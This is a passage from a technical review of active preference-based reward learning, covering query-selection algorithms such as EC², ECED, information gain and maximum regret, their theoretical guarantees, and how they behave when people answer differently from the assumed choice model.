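2. Draw an edge between every two patterns in different groups, with a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
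3. For each query, calculate the expected weight of the edges it would cut. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the pattern at either end.
4. Ask the query that cuts the most weight per unit of cost, remove the patterns that the answer rules out, and repeat until no edges are left.

The example with 100 patterns has 99 edges, all ending at pattern 100. Query 100 cuts all 99 whatever the answer. Query 1 cuts all 99 if the answer is yes, which has a probability of 1%, and only one if the answer is no, so it cuts 1.98 on average. EC² therefore selects query 100 and then stops because no edges remain.

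Sometimes even the full pattern leaves doubt about the hypothesis. Golovin and colleagues instead group the patterns by decision, placing each with the decision that would have the lowest expected loss if the learner had seen the whole pattern. EC² stops once all the patterns consistent with the answers so far are in the same group, even if that group's decision might still be wrong.

The weight cut is adaptive submodular, which lets Golovin and colleagues apply the 2010 cost theorem. The total weight Q is at most 1 and the lightest edge weighs at least p_min², where p_min is now the probability of the least likely pattern. This gives

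expected cost of EC² ≤ (2 ln(1/p_min) + 1) × expected cost of the best policy.

The best policy here is the cheapest one that always reaches the same conclusion as the full pattern.

This bound depends directly on the cost theorem, so the theorem's faulty proof does affect it. The later theorem by Cui and Nagarajan can replace the cost theorem, because Golovin and colleagues show that the weight cut depends only on the answers received. With the same Q and p_min, the factor becomes 4(1 + 2 ln(1/p_min)), which is still logarithmic but four times as large. With eight equally likely hypotheses, 1,000 queries and exactly one wrong answer, there are 8,000 patterns, and the factor rises from 19 to 76.

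EC² can handle mistakes that are correlated in complicated ways, as long as the learner knows the probability of every pattern of answers. Its guarantee is useful when mistakes are few or follow a simple structure, but not when every answer is independently noisy. Under the logistic model, every combination of answers is possible, so 20 queries give each hypothesis 1,048,576 patterns, and the least likely of them has less than a millionth of that hypothesis's probability. With eight hypotheses, the approximation factor is then at least 33 in the original guarantee and at least 131 in the repaired one. Both are weaker than the trivial bound of 20, since asking all 20 queries costs at most 20 times as much as the best policy if the queries cost the same and at least one is necessary. A larger pool doesn't help, because each additional query adds at least 1.4 to the original factor and only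 1 to the trivial bound.

All those patterns also make EC² slow. Golovin and colleagues suggest a faster approximation, EffECXtive, but the bound for EC² does not extend to it. EffECXtive scores a query by how much it is expected to raise the sum of the squared posterior probabilities. A query whose answer is a coin toss leaves the posterior unchanged, so it scores zero. In the lottery simulations, EffECXtive beat information gain when the learner knew the parameters of each theory and did marginally worse when the learner didn't.

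### Discounting edges instead of cutting them

Listing patterns would be unnecessary if the edges could join the hypotheses themselves. A noisy answer would then reduce an edge's weight without cutting it. Computing the new weight as in Bayes' rule, by multiplying the probability at each end by the likelihood of the answer, fails for reasons shown in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016).

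Their example has three hypotheses with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the first two of which lead to the same decision. A coin toss halves the probability at both ends of every edge, so it removes three quarters of the edge weight, or 0.18. A noise-free query that singles out the first hypothesis removes 0.112 on average. A learner that scores queries this way would choose the coin toss.

Their algorithm, ECED (equivalence class edge discounting), scores queries differently. For each possible answer and each hypothesis h, it calculates

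λ = P(answer | h) / P(most likely answer | h).

This equals 1 if h predicts the answer, and is smaller otherwise. An edge between two hypotheses loses a share 1 − λλ′ of its weight. ECED then subtracts an offset of 1 − (largest λ)², which removes the credit for an answer that is equally unlikely under every hypothesis. After the person answers, the learner updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

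The queries from the previous section show the difference. The hurried and careful passengers are again equally likely and lead to different decisions, so a single edge connects them.

| Query | Weight removed with plain Bayesian discounting | Weight removed as ECED scores it | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical drives | 75% | 0% | 0 bits |
| C or D | 80% | 63% | 0.16 bits |
| C or D, with the feature differences tripled | 95% | 95% | 0.72 bits |
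| A or B | 59% | 0% | 0 bits |

Plain discounting rates a choice between two identical drives almost as highly as the choice between C and D. ECED gives both useless queries a score of zero and ranks the other two in the same order as information gain does.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound for queries with two answers and independent mistakes. To bring the expected probability of a wrong conclusion below δ, ECED needs a number of queries of order

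k / (1 − 2ε)² × (ln(kn/δ) × ln(n/δ))².

Here n is the number of hypotheses and ε is the error rate of the noisiest query. The benchmark k is the number of queries the best policy needs in its worst case, but that policy has to meet a stricter error target than ECED does. The proof compares one greedy step with k steps of the best policy, much as the fixed-budget proof does. It doesn't use the cost theorem, so the repairs don't affect it.

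The formula's dependence on noise is reasonable. The first factor is 1.6k for an error rate of 10%, 4.7k for 27% and 100k for 45%. The logarithms are the problem, because with 1,000 hypotheses, a 5% error target and k = 20, the squared term alone is about 16,000, before any hidden constant. The theorem shows that the number of queries grows slowly with the number of hypotheses, but it gives no usable figure for someone who will answer only 20 questions.

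ECED's guarantee also requires each query to have the same error rate whichever hypothesis is true, which is not the case under the logistic model. The hurried and careful passengers are equally reliable when they choose between C and D, but a passenger with weights of 0.8 and −0.4 gives both drives the same reward and so answers at random. ECED can still run on such a problem, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

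Chen and colleagues tested ECED on learning preferences from pairwise comparisons, with 20 possible conclusions and 1,000 simulated trials. ECED had consistently lower error than all four alternatives, including information gain about the conclusion and plain Bayesian discounting. Plain discounting did poorly, probably because it picked noisy, uninformative queries. ECED reached zero error after about 12 queries when answers were almost perfectly consistent, but needed many more when there was more noise. In a second experiment, which distinguished six economic theories, plain discounting did about as well as ECED. Neither experiment included a random baseline, and the simulated answers came from the same noise model that the learner used.

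### What information gain can promise

Published statements about information gain seem to contradict each other. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues presented a theorem for a finite pool with no sampling error. They said that greedy selection is at least 1 − ε times as informative as the optimal sequence of queries once it has asked ln(1/ε) times as many. A year later, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, which has most of the same authors, stated that information gain has no guarantee because it is submodular but not adaptive submodular. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) also say that no guarantee is known.

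The answer depends on whether "optimal sequence" means the best fixed set of queries, chosen before the person answers any, or the best adaptive policy, which picks each query based on earlier answers. The 2019 proof uses the submodularity of information over sets of queries, so it supports only a comparison with the best fixed set.

That comparison is well founded. If answers are independent given the weights, the information from a set of queries is the joint entropy of the answers minus the noise entropy of each one. The joint entropy has diminishing returns and the noise terms add up, so the difference has diminishing returns too. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) uses this property, called submodularity, to guarantee a fraction close to 1 − 1/e of the best value when choosing a fixed set of observations.

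The argument extends to a learner that updates after every answer. Given any answers so far, the queries in the best fixed set together add at most the sum of the information each would add alone. The fixed-budget proof then works with that set replacing the best policy. After the same number of queries, the learner has on average at least 63% of the information that the set provides.

But the best fixed set can be a weak benchmark. With a million equally likely hypotheses ordered along a line and noise-free answers, twenty cuts chosen in advance divide the line into 21 groups and yield at most 4.4 bits. Choosing the twenty cuts adaptively identifies the hypothesis, which yields 19.9 bits. A guarantee of 63% of the best fixed set's information is therefore only 2.8 bits, although greedy selection gets all 19.9.

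The proof can't extend to the adaptive benchmark because an answer can make later queries more valuable. Suppose the learner is 90% sure that the passenger is hurried, and each passenger picks their preferred option with probability 0.95. A query that separates the two passengers gains 0.30 bits. If the answer is the unexpected one, the probability of the hurried passenger falls to 32%, and a second query of the same kind gains 0.64 bits. Unlike a fixed set of queries, an adaptive policy can save later queries for cases like this.

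This also means that a stopping rule Bıyık and colleagues describe as optimal can stop too early. The rule subtracts a cost from each query's information gain and stops when the result is negative for every query. That is right if the alternative is a fixed list of queries, whose total gain can't exceed the sum of the separate gains, but it can be wrong for a learner that reacts to answers. If each query in the last example costs 0.30 bits, the rule stops before the first, which gains 0.298 bits. A learner that asks it anyway, and asks a second only after a surprising answer, gains 0.387 bits on average for an expected cost of 0.342 bits.

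*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015), by Chen, Hassani, Karbasi and Krause, proves that greedy information gain obtains nearly maximal information even under persistent noise, as long as the noise leaves the underlying answers sufficiently separable. The same paper gives examples in which separability is too low and the greedy policy fails to choose informative queries. In their later paper on ECED, Chen and colleagues describe the favourable case as one where answers are independent given what the learner wants to know.

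The standard reward model satisfies that independence, because the answers depend only on the weights the learner is estimating. Separability is more doubtful, because under the logistic model a person comparing two nearly equal drives answers almost at random, even if they slightly prefer one. So the result makes it more plausible that information gain works well with clear-cut questions, but it doesn't provide a general guarantee for reward learning.

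Without independence, information gain can fail badly. Golovin and colleagues construct an example, restated here in terms of preferences. There are 1,024 possible preferences, each numbered with ten binary digits. Ten queries each test a different digit, but there is a 50% chance that the person has confused the two answer buttons, which would reverse all ten answers. One further query reveals whether they have. The remaining useful queries each test for one particular preference, and the confusion does not affect them.

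The sensible plan is to check the buttons and then ask for the ten digits, which takes 11 queries. But neither the check nor any single digit changes the probabilities of the 1,024 preferences by itself, so each has an immediate gain of zero. A learner that maximises information about the preference therefore goes through the numbers one at a time and needs about 512 queries on average.

If the learner instead measured information about the preference and the buttons together, each of those 11 queries would gain a full bit and greedy selection would be optimal. But in the example with 100 patterns, the learner wasted queries because it counted information about irrelevant quirks. A designer therefore has to decide which hidden facts to count, and neither choice is safe in every problem.

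Ellis and colleagues give a conditional guarantee for a wider family of objectives, which score a query by how well the reward functions that remain plausible would agree with each other. If the chosen measure of agreement makes the objective adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, Golovin and Krause's fixed-budget theorem applies. Ellis and colleagues don't show that the measures in their experiments meet this condition, and they acknowledge that common objectives in active reward learning are not adaptive submodular.

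### When gains rise only a little

An objective can violate adaptive submodularity slightly, and it would be odd if the whole guarantee then disappeared. Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, measure the size of the violation with the adaptive submodularity ratio:

γ = min over ψ and π of [ Σₑ P(π asks e | ψ) × Δ(e | ψ) ] / Δ(π | ψ).

The minimum is over every record ψ of up to ℓ answers and every policy π that asks at most k further queries. The numerator sums each query's gain if the learner asked it immediately, weighted by the probability that the policy ever asks it. The denominator is the expected gain from running the whole policy. If gains never rise as answers come in, the policy can't achieve more than the sum in the numerator, and γ is 1. If early answers make later queries more valuable, γ is lower.

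For an adaptive monotone objective, greedy selection then satisfies

f_avg(greedy, ℓ queries) ≥ (1 − e^(−γℓ/k)) × f_avg(any policy, k queries).

This is the bound for α-approximate greedy selection with γ in place of 1/α. Choosing the best query under an inaccurate objective therefore has the same kind of guarantee as choosing a suboptimal query under the exact objective.

Fujii and Sakaue bound γ for a problem in which an advertiser picks k advertisements one at a time and sees which customers each one reaches. In a broad class of models of how influence spreads, γ is at least (k + 1)/(2k). With 20 advertisements, this bound is 0.525, so greedy selection is guaranteed at least 41% of the best policy's expected value, compared with 63% under full adaptive submodularity. The guarantee stays above 39% for any number of advertisements.

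Finding γ for a reward-learning problem is much harder. γ is a minimum over every possible record of answers, so a single unlikely record can lower it. With Bıyık and Sadigh's pool of 500,000 queries, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ possible records of just two answers, and each one requires a search over policies. γ also depends on the prior and the noise level, so a designer who changed either would have to start again.

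Trying out a few policies gives only upper bounds on γ, so it doesn't solve this. For information gain with the eight hypotheses and noise-free cuts, the halving policy gains three bits. If each were asked at the very start, its first, second and third queries would gain an average of 1, 0.81 and 0.75 bits, a total of 2.56. So γ is at most 2.56/3, or 0.85, and the guarantee for three queries can't exceed 57%, even though greedy selection is optimal here. Checking other policies or records could only lower these limits. A guarantee needs a lower bound on γ, which takes a proof based on the structure of the problem. Fujii and Sakaue have such proofs for advertising and for selecting features in regression, but neither problem has the structure of a person making noisy choices between trajectories.

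## When people do not answer as the model assumes

Every guarantee discussed so far averages over answers drawn from the learner's own choice model. If people answer differently from that model, the theorems are still true, but they no longer guarantee how well the learner will do with those people.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and the learner assumes that each answer favours the true one 95% of the time, but the person is only 70% reliable, with independent mistakes. Five answers in a row favour the same hypothesis. The learner multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19 each time, and 19⁵ is about 2.5 million, so it calculates a one in 2.5 million chance that this hypothesis is wrong. The correct factor is 0.7/0.3, which gives odds of about 69 to 1 after five answers, or a one in 70 chance of error.

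Five agreeing answers are strong evidence under both the assumed and the true reliability, so the overconfidence does little harm here. It does more harm if it makes the learner stop early. A learner that stops once it assigns 99% probability to one hypothesis needs a lead of only two answers, which takes about 3.4 queries on average, but it picks the right hypothesis only 84% of the time. With the true reliability, it would need a lead of six, which takes about 15 queries.

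*Near-Optimality and Robustness of Greedy Algorithms for Bayesian Pool-Based Active Learning* (Nguyen, 2015) bounds the damage from a wrong prior, which distorts the learner's beliefs once. A wrong choice model distorts them with every answer, so even if each likelihood is within 10% of the truth, the odds between two hypotheses can be wrong by a factor of 55 after 20 answers.

### Different questions, different conclusions

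In the example above, more answers would eventually lead the learner to the right hypothesis, because it misjudges only how strong the evidence is. The problem is worse when no hypothesis matches the way the person answers. The posterior then concentrates on whichever hypothesis fits best, and which one that is can depend on the queries. If the learner asks query q a total of n_q times, the log odds of hypothesis h over h′ change on average by

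Σ n_q × [ KL(true answers to q ‖ h′) − KL(true answers to q ‖ h) ],

where each KL divergence compares a hypothesis's predictions with the person's real answer probabilities. The person determines the terms in brackets, but the learner chooses the counts n_q.

Suppose, in the example of the hurried and careful passengers, that nine-tenths of the comparisons in the pool are like the one between drives C and D, and the rest are the same comparison with the feature differences tripled. One passenger answers the ordinary comparisons exactly as the careful hypothesis predicts, picking the faster drive 27% of the time, but picks it 70% of the time in the exaggerated ones, perhaps because near misses look exciting on a screen.

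Under the logistic model, an answer to an ordinary comparison moves the log odds by 1, and an answer to an exaggerated comparison moves them by 3. A learner that picks queries at random drifts towards "careful" by about 0.3 per answer. A learner that maximises information gain always chooses the exaggerated comparison, whatever its current estimate, because its model treats an answer to an ordinary comparison as a noisier version of the same evidence. It drifts towards "hurried" by 1.2 per answer. After 20 typical answers, 14 of them for the faster drive, it gives odds of about 26 billion to one that the passenger is hurried. Greedy selection chose the best queries according to the model, but they led to the wrong conclusion about ordinary driving.

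### Tests in which the learner chooses its queries

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, found this kind of failure in simulated preference learning. Their learner has 200 gambles to ask about, each with some chance of a gain and otherwise a loss, and the person either takes the gamble or declines it. The learner uses a simple form of expected utility theory, in which a gamble with probability p of gaining G and otherwise losing L is worth

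p·G^α − (1 − p)·L^α,

and α is the only unknown. The simulated people instead follow cumulative prospect theory, which describes human choices better. It distorts probabilities and gives losses extra weight.

The learner's formula gives an even bet to win or lose $10 a value of zero for every α, so every hypothesis predicts that the person will accept it half the time. But a simulated person with mid-range settings (losses weighted 1.5 times as much as gains, and the other two parameters at 0.5) accepts only about a third of the time. More answers cannot correct this prediction, because the learner can adjust only α.

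Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 queries each and measured how well the learner predicted choices on all 200 gambles. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, random selection and information gain ended up equally accurate, but information gain reached that accuracy faster. When they followed prospect theory, information gain produced systematically worse predictions than random selection. The bias tended to be larger when the model fitted the person less well.

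Random selection has one advantage in this test, since random queries come from the same 200 gambles as the final test. In reward learning, random queries may be much less representative. A pool of drives with random steering and acceleration may not resemble the situations a car will meet, so random queries from it don't guarantee a good fit in those situations.

This bias can appear even when misleading answers don't influence the choice of queries. Sloman and colleagues also fitted a straight line to data from a curve. In that problem, information gain depends only on the queries asked so far, so the learner could plan all its queries before seeing any data. It still did worse than random sampling, because it collected a lopsided set of points and the line fitted poorly elsewhere.

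A bound in Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, shows how lopsided data can magnify a model's error. For predictions of a numerical outcome, the expected squared error is at most

C × (B² + a sampling term − an interaction term).

B is the largest gap between the truth and the best prediction the model can make. C measures how unrepresentative the training data are. If one kind of case makes up 20% of what the learner must predict but only 2% of its training data, C is at least 10. The interaction term depends on whether the learner's estimation errors reinforce or offset the model's built-in error. The theorem assumes that every possible query has some chance of appearing in the training data, so it doesn't cover a learner that asks only exaggerated comparisons.

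Tang and colleagues turn this into two rules for choosing queries. One multiplies information gain by a score for how representative the query would make the data. The other also favours queries where the two kinds of error are expected to offset each other. In a test that fitted a line to a curve, the first rule beat both ordinary information gain and random selection, and the second did better still. The second rule was also best at locating sound sources and at choosing when to take blood samples, although its queries were the least representative in both tasks, so representative data only partly explain the results. The rules have settings that the designer must tune, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that either rule will choose good queries.

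### Tests of inference alone

Two other studies examine wrong models of people, using demonstrations instead of comparisons. The learner does not choose its data in either study, so they show how much a wrong model can distort the inferred reward but not whether active selection makes this worse.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. In the proof, the demonstrator favours the exact actions in the data, but only within ranges so narrow that overall behaviour barely changes. This construction does not carry over to a two-way comparison, which has only two possible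 answers. A small change in their probabilities can greatly alter the evidence from one answer only if that answer was very unlikely to begin with.

Their second theorem is more encouraging, because it gives a condition under which improving the model lowers an upper bound on the reward error. The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters vary. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's. But the logistic model for comparisons doesn't meet this condition when there are two or more weights. A single comparison gives no information about changes in the weights that leave the reward difference the same, so the curvature in those directions is zero. A varied set of comparisons can supply the missing curvature,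 which is another reason not to let a learner ask the same kind of question repeatedly.

Hong and colleagues also tested the effect in a simulated lunar lander, where the unknown reward parameter is the location of the landing pad. Ten people supplied demonstrations, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, treated that policy as the true human behaviour, and moved the learner's model towards it in steps. The reward error fell as the model improved. They found no sign that a small modelling error could cause a large reward error, but they tested only one policy, trained on ten people's demonstrations, in one game with one unknown parameter.

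*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with specific biases, such as short-sightedness or an illusion of control over chance events. A learner that made the usual assumption of noisy rationality could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the data and kept its prior. Assuming the correct type of bias often improved the results substantially, even when the learner had the strength of the bias wrong.

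They also found in simulation that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the learner models it correctly, so a better model of the person can do more than prevent errors. In a merging task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and the learner gained almost no information. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed, and the learner gained about one of the two bits needed to identify the reward.

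### Learning the noise level and allowing "about equal"

If the designer doesn't know how reliable a person is, the learner can treat reliability as another unknown. Suppose the true reliability is 70%, and the learner assigns equal prior probability to 70% and 95%. The table compares this learner's confidence in the leading hypothesis with that of a learner that assumes 95%. The last column is for a tempered update, discussed below, which raises each likelihood to the power 0.6.

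| Split of five answers | How often it happens | Correct confidence | Assumes 95% | Learns reliability | Tempered update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 98.6% | 99.99996% | 99.7% | 99.985% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 92.7% | 99.985% | 95.2% | 99.5% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% | 95% | 71.2% | 85.4% |

Learning how reliable a person is helps most when their answers conflict. Five agreeing answers make the person look more reliable than they are, but one conflicting answer largely corrects the overestimate.

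Bıyık and colleagues describe two ways to handle an unknown noise level in reward learning. The learner can choose queries for what they reveal about the weights, averaging over the possible noise levels, but this requires a separate set of weight samples for each level. Treating the weights and noise as one combined unknown is quicker, but some queries may then go towards learning about the noise. Either way, the learner must fix the length of the weight vector w, because increasing it has the same effect on the predicted answers as reducing the noise.

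They tested the quicker method on a related unknown, the perception threshold that leads people to answer "about equal". At a threshold of 1, a person comparing drives A and B picks the better drive half the time, the worse one 12% of the time and "about equal" otherwise. Without the "about equal" option, the person picks the worse drive 27% of the time. For 100 simulated users with different thresholds, learning was slower when the learner had to estimate the threshold than when it knew it, but still faster than without the option. In the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks, learning slowed when the researchers discarded the "about equal" answers, so those answers were also informative in themselves.

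With either remedy, a hypothesis becomes a combination of weights, noise level and threshold. The probabilities of the possible answers still add up to one, so if the enlarged model is correct, volume removal keeps its 63% guarantee and information gain keeps its guarantee relative to the best fixed set of queries. But these guarantees now apply to what the learner finds out about the whole combination, and little of that may concern the weights.

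Neither remedy helps if the person departs from the model in some other way. In the near-miss example, a learner that could adjust the noise level would infer from 14 of 20 answers favouring the faster drive that the passenger was in a hurry but answered unreliably.

### Giving each answer less weight

A tempered update reduces the influence of every answer by raising its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1:

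posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × P(answer | w)^α.

This α is an exponent, unrelated to the α of approximate greedy selection or the one in the gamble formula. In the reliability example, an exponent of 0.29 would turn the assumed factor of 19 into the correct 2.33. But to calculate that exponent, the designer would need to know the person's true reliability, which could go directly into the model instead.

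*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) derives the tempered update from a game. The experimenter chooses a query, and an adversary then chooses the true distribution of the data, within a fixed KL divergence of the assumed model. The tempered update is the best one against the adversary's worst choice, and its exponent gets smaller as the allowed divergence grows. The same argument gives a robust version of information gain, which favours queries whose gains vary less.

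In two simulated problems, the data were more variable than the model assumed. Ordinary posteriors were badly overconfident in both, and tempering improved them. In one problem, the task was to divide subjects between two groups to estimate two success rates. With ordinary updates, the optimal division had an average error of 0.106, barely better than 0.109 for a random one. Tempering with an exponent of 0.115 lowered these errors to 0.071 and 0.090. In the other problem, linear regression, the choice of query mattered far more than tempering. Query choice cut the error from 0.68 to 0.26 with ordinary updates, and tempering lowered that only to 0.25.

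*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) includes a task closer to reward learning. A simulated person compares two baskets of three goods on a sliding scale, and the learner has ten queries to work out their preferences. In one test, the researchers shifted about 40% of the answers towards one end of the scale, by at least half its length or to the end if that was nearer. In another, the noise setting was four or ten times what the learner assumed. Tempering with an exponent of 0.6 gave low prediction error in both tests and when the model was correct. However, ten queries took over two hours of computation, which is too slow for someone waiting for the next question.

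The right amount of tempering varied between tasks. When the task was to choose blood-sampling times and the model was wrong, an exponent of 0.2 made predictions worse as more data came in. Another robust update, which gives less weight to surprising observations, did well on that task when the model was wrong but learned more slowly than the ordinary method when the model was right. That update needs the derivative of the likelihood with respect to the observation, so it can't handle choices between two options. Barlas and colleagues say that a method for setting the exponent in experimental design would be useful, and Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the exponent as a subjective judgement made before seeing any data.

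Tempering also can't change which hypothesis a given set of answers favours, however the exponent is tuned, because it shrinks every change in the log odds by the same proportion. In the near-miss example, an exponent of 0.3 would reduce the odds on "hurried" from 26 billion to one to about 1,300 to one, but they would still favour the wrong hypothesis and keep growing.

Sloman and colleagues saw something similar when they made the learner assume more noise than there was. In the regression problem, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise eliminated the disadvantage of active selection. The benefit came from less confident predictions, which are penalized less when they are wrong. Better queries were not the reason, because the increase worked almost as well with the queries the learner would have chosen under the original noise setting. Assuming more noise also reduced the bias in the gambling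 task, but the learner then learns less from each answer.

Volume removal loses its guarantee under tempering, as it did with the simplified likelihood, because the likelihoods of the possible answers no longer add up to one. With an exponent of 0.6, for example, likelihoods of 0.73 and 0.27 become 0.83 and 0.45, which add up to 1.28. Abdulsamad and colleagues prove a different kind of bound, for a learner that chooses its query at random from a distribution and estimates the robust information gain from samples. With high probability, the true gain is at least the estimate minus a known margin. This bound controls estimation error within one round, but it doesn't compare a greedy sequence of queries with the best adaptive policy.

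### Mixing in random queries

Sloman and colleagues also suggest adding some exploratory queries. If the choice model is correct, this weakens the fixed-budget guarantee only slightly. Random queries never increase the expected shortfall from the best policy when the objective is adaptive monotone, and each greedy query still reduces that shortfall by its usual share. With one query in five chosen at random, the guarantee falls from 63% to 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%.

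If the model is wrong, random queries limit how unrepresentative the data can be. When a fifth of the queries come from the same distribution as the situations that matter, C in the bound from Tang and colleagues can't exceed 5. The limit of 5 is only a guide, because their theorem doesn't cover a learner that chooses the other queries based on earlier answers. A pool of random trajectories also may not match the distribution of situations that matter.

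A few random queries may not be enough to change the conclusion. In the near-miss example, about 80% of the queries would have to be random before the learner drifted towards "careful", because each exaggerated answer affects its estimate so strongly. The random answers are more useful as a separate test of the model. Suppose the learner sets aside nine ordinary comparisons. There is an 80% chance that this passenger would pick the faster drive in at most three of them, but only a 1.5% chance that a truly hurried passenger would. Such a result would therefore be a strong sign that the learner's conclusion doesn't hold for ordinary driving.

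## Knowing the reward weights and producing good behaviour

Even if the choice model is right and every step works as the theorems assume, the guarantees cover only what has been learned about the reward weights, measured for example by how much probability has been removed or how much information has been gained. The person cares about how the robot behaves, and a learner can do well at either learning the weights or producing good behaviour while doing badly at the other.

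Take a road that allows only three drives. It has an open lane, so the fastest drive also keeps furthest from other cars.

| Drive | Speed | Closeness | Reward with weights (1, 0) | Reward with weights (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| G | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

One passenger cares only about speed and the other only about room. Their weight vectors are at right angles, so the alignment between them is 0, yet they rank the three drives identically. The car can serve either passenger perfectly without knowing which one it has. A learner that maximises information gain would still ask about drives C and D from the earlier examples, because the answer would distinguish the two passengers.

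Conversely, the weights (0.72, −0.69) and (0.69, −0.72) can produce different behaviour even though their alignment is above 0.999. Suppose the car can either overtake, with speed 2 and closeness 2, or stay behind, with speed 1 and closeness 1. Overtaking scores higher under the first weights, and staying behind scores higher under the second.

Confusing these two passengers costs only 0.03 units of reward. In general, if the true weights are w and the robot optimises w′, its behaviour falls short of the best by at most

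‖w − w′‖ × ‖φ(best behaviour) − φ(chosen behaviour)‖,

because the chosen behaviour scores at least as well as the best one under w′. Nearly correct weights are therefore risky mainly when the features of the available behaviours differ greatly. If the speeds and closeness values were a hundred times larger, the same confusion would cost 3 units.

### Why 63% of the objective is not 63% of the reward

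Suppose there are 64 equally likely hypotheses about a person, one for each combination of six yes-or-no facts, and one noise-free query for each fact. Only one fact matters for the robot's task: whether the person prefers it to pass on their left or their right. The robot earns a reward of 1 for passing on the preferred side and 0 for passing on the other.

A learner that asks about the other five facts is left with two hypotheses. It has removed 97% of the probability, the most any policy can remove with five queries, but its expected reward is still 0.5, as it was before the first query. A learner that asks only about the side removes 50% of the probability and earns the full reward. Greedy selection scores all six queries equally, so it may leave the one about the side until last. A policy can therefore reach the optimal value of the objective without improving behaviour, even when improvement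 is possible.

A percentage of the best reward isn't well defined unless the reward scale has a fixed zero. If the best behaviour has a reward of 1 and another has 0.5, adding 10 to every reward changes no preference but raises the second behaviour from 50% to about 95% of the best reward.

A learner could instead score each query by how much it should raise the reward the robot will earn, which decision theorists call the value of information. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) shows that this objective is not submodular even in simple models, because it can take several observations to change a decision. Suppose the learner assigns an 80% probability to the person preferring the left, and each answer is right with probability 0.73. One contrary answer lowers the learner's estimate to 60%, so the robot still passes on the left. Two contrary answers lower it to 35%,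 and the robot switches. A single query therefore has no value, though a pair does, so a learner that looks only one query ahead scores every query at zero. Golovin and colleagues show that greedy selection by value of information can do far worse than the best policy, in examples like the one with the reversed buttons.

### Grouping weights by the path they produce

Researchers have instead looked for objectives that ignore differences in reward weights that have no effect on behaviour. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, study a robot that travels through a factory. A user marks constraints on a map, such as one-way roads and areas to avoid. Each constraint has a hidden weight, which is the penalty for violating it, measured in travel time. The robot takes the path that minimises travel time plus penalties.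 An equivalence region is the set of all weightings that lead to the same best path, and the learner assigns probabilities to these regions.

Each query compares two paths. The person's answer has a likelihood of, say, 0.9 for a region where every weighting favours the path they pick, 0.1 where every weighting favours the other path, and 0.5 where the weightings disagree. The objective is the expected fall in unnormalised probability, summed over regions. This is volume removal with regions in place of individual weightings.

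Wilde and colleagues argue in an appendix that the objective is adaptive submodular if the learner can choose both paths freely. Their algorithm does not allow this, because it always offers the robot's current path as one of the two options so that the robot can keep working while the person gives feedback. The available queries then depend on earlier answers, and the best pair of paths may not be among them. The algorithm also works with a sample of the regions, because counting them all is #P-hard, which makes an efficient exact method very unlikely. For the greedy rule itself, the paper proves only that it finds the right path if queries are unlimited and answers are right more than half the time.

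The objective also shares a flaw with volume removal. Suppose there are 100 equally likely regions. One query puts 50 on each side, while another puts one on each side and cuts through the middle of the other 98. Both queries make the two answers equally likely, so both remove half of the total, although the first is far more informative. In a later paper, Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that learning can be slow when every available query updates the belief about only a few regions.

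The method was tested on the layout of a real industrial facility, with 26 to 52 constraints and simulated users. Within 30 queries, it identified the best path in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for volume removal. When the simulated users made mistakes 20% of the time, these rates fell to 42% and 20%. Volume removal was the only baseline, and it also had to offer the current path and choose from the sampled regions. Without a random baseline, the results don't show how much either method gains from choosing its queries.

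### Asking about the most costly mistake

Equivalence regions treat all wrong paths as equally bad. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, take the size of the mistake into account. They sample weightings, find the best path for each, and show the person the pair of paths A and B with the highest

p(w_A) × p(w_B) × [ r(A | w_B) + r(B | w_A) ].

A is the best path for the weights w_A, and p(w_A) is their posterior probability. For tasks with rewards, r(A | w_B) is the fraction of the best possible reward that a person with weights w_B would lose if the robot chose A. In the example with 64 hypotheses, r is zero for any two people who prefer the same side, so this learner asks about the side first. The paper describes the rule as a heuristic and proves no bound for it.

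The experiments compared maximum regret with information gain over ten queries, and were repeated 200 times with simulated users who answered according to the logistic model. Success was measured by the error in the weights, based on alignment, and by path error, which is how much worse the learned path is than the user's best path.

| Task | Error in the weights | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | Information gain does better | Regret learns faster at first, and the two end about equal |
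| Driving, with extra features | Both make little progress | Regret does better, with a median near zero after eight queries |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | Both do equally badly | Regret does much better, and nearly all trials converge after five queries |

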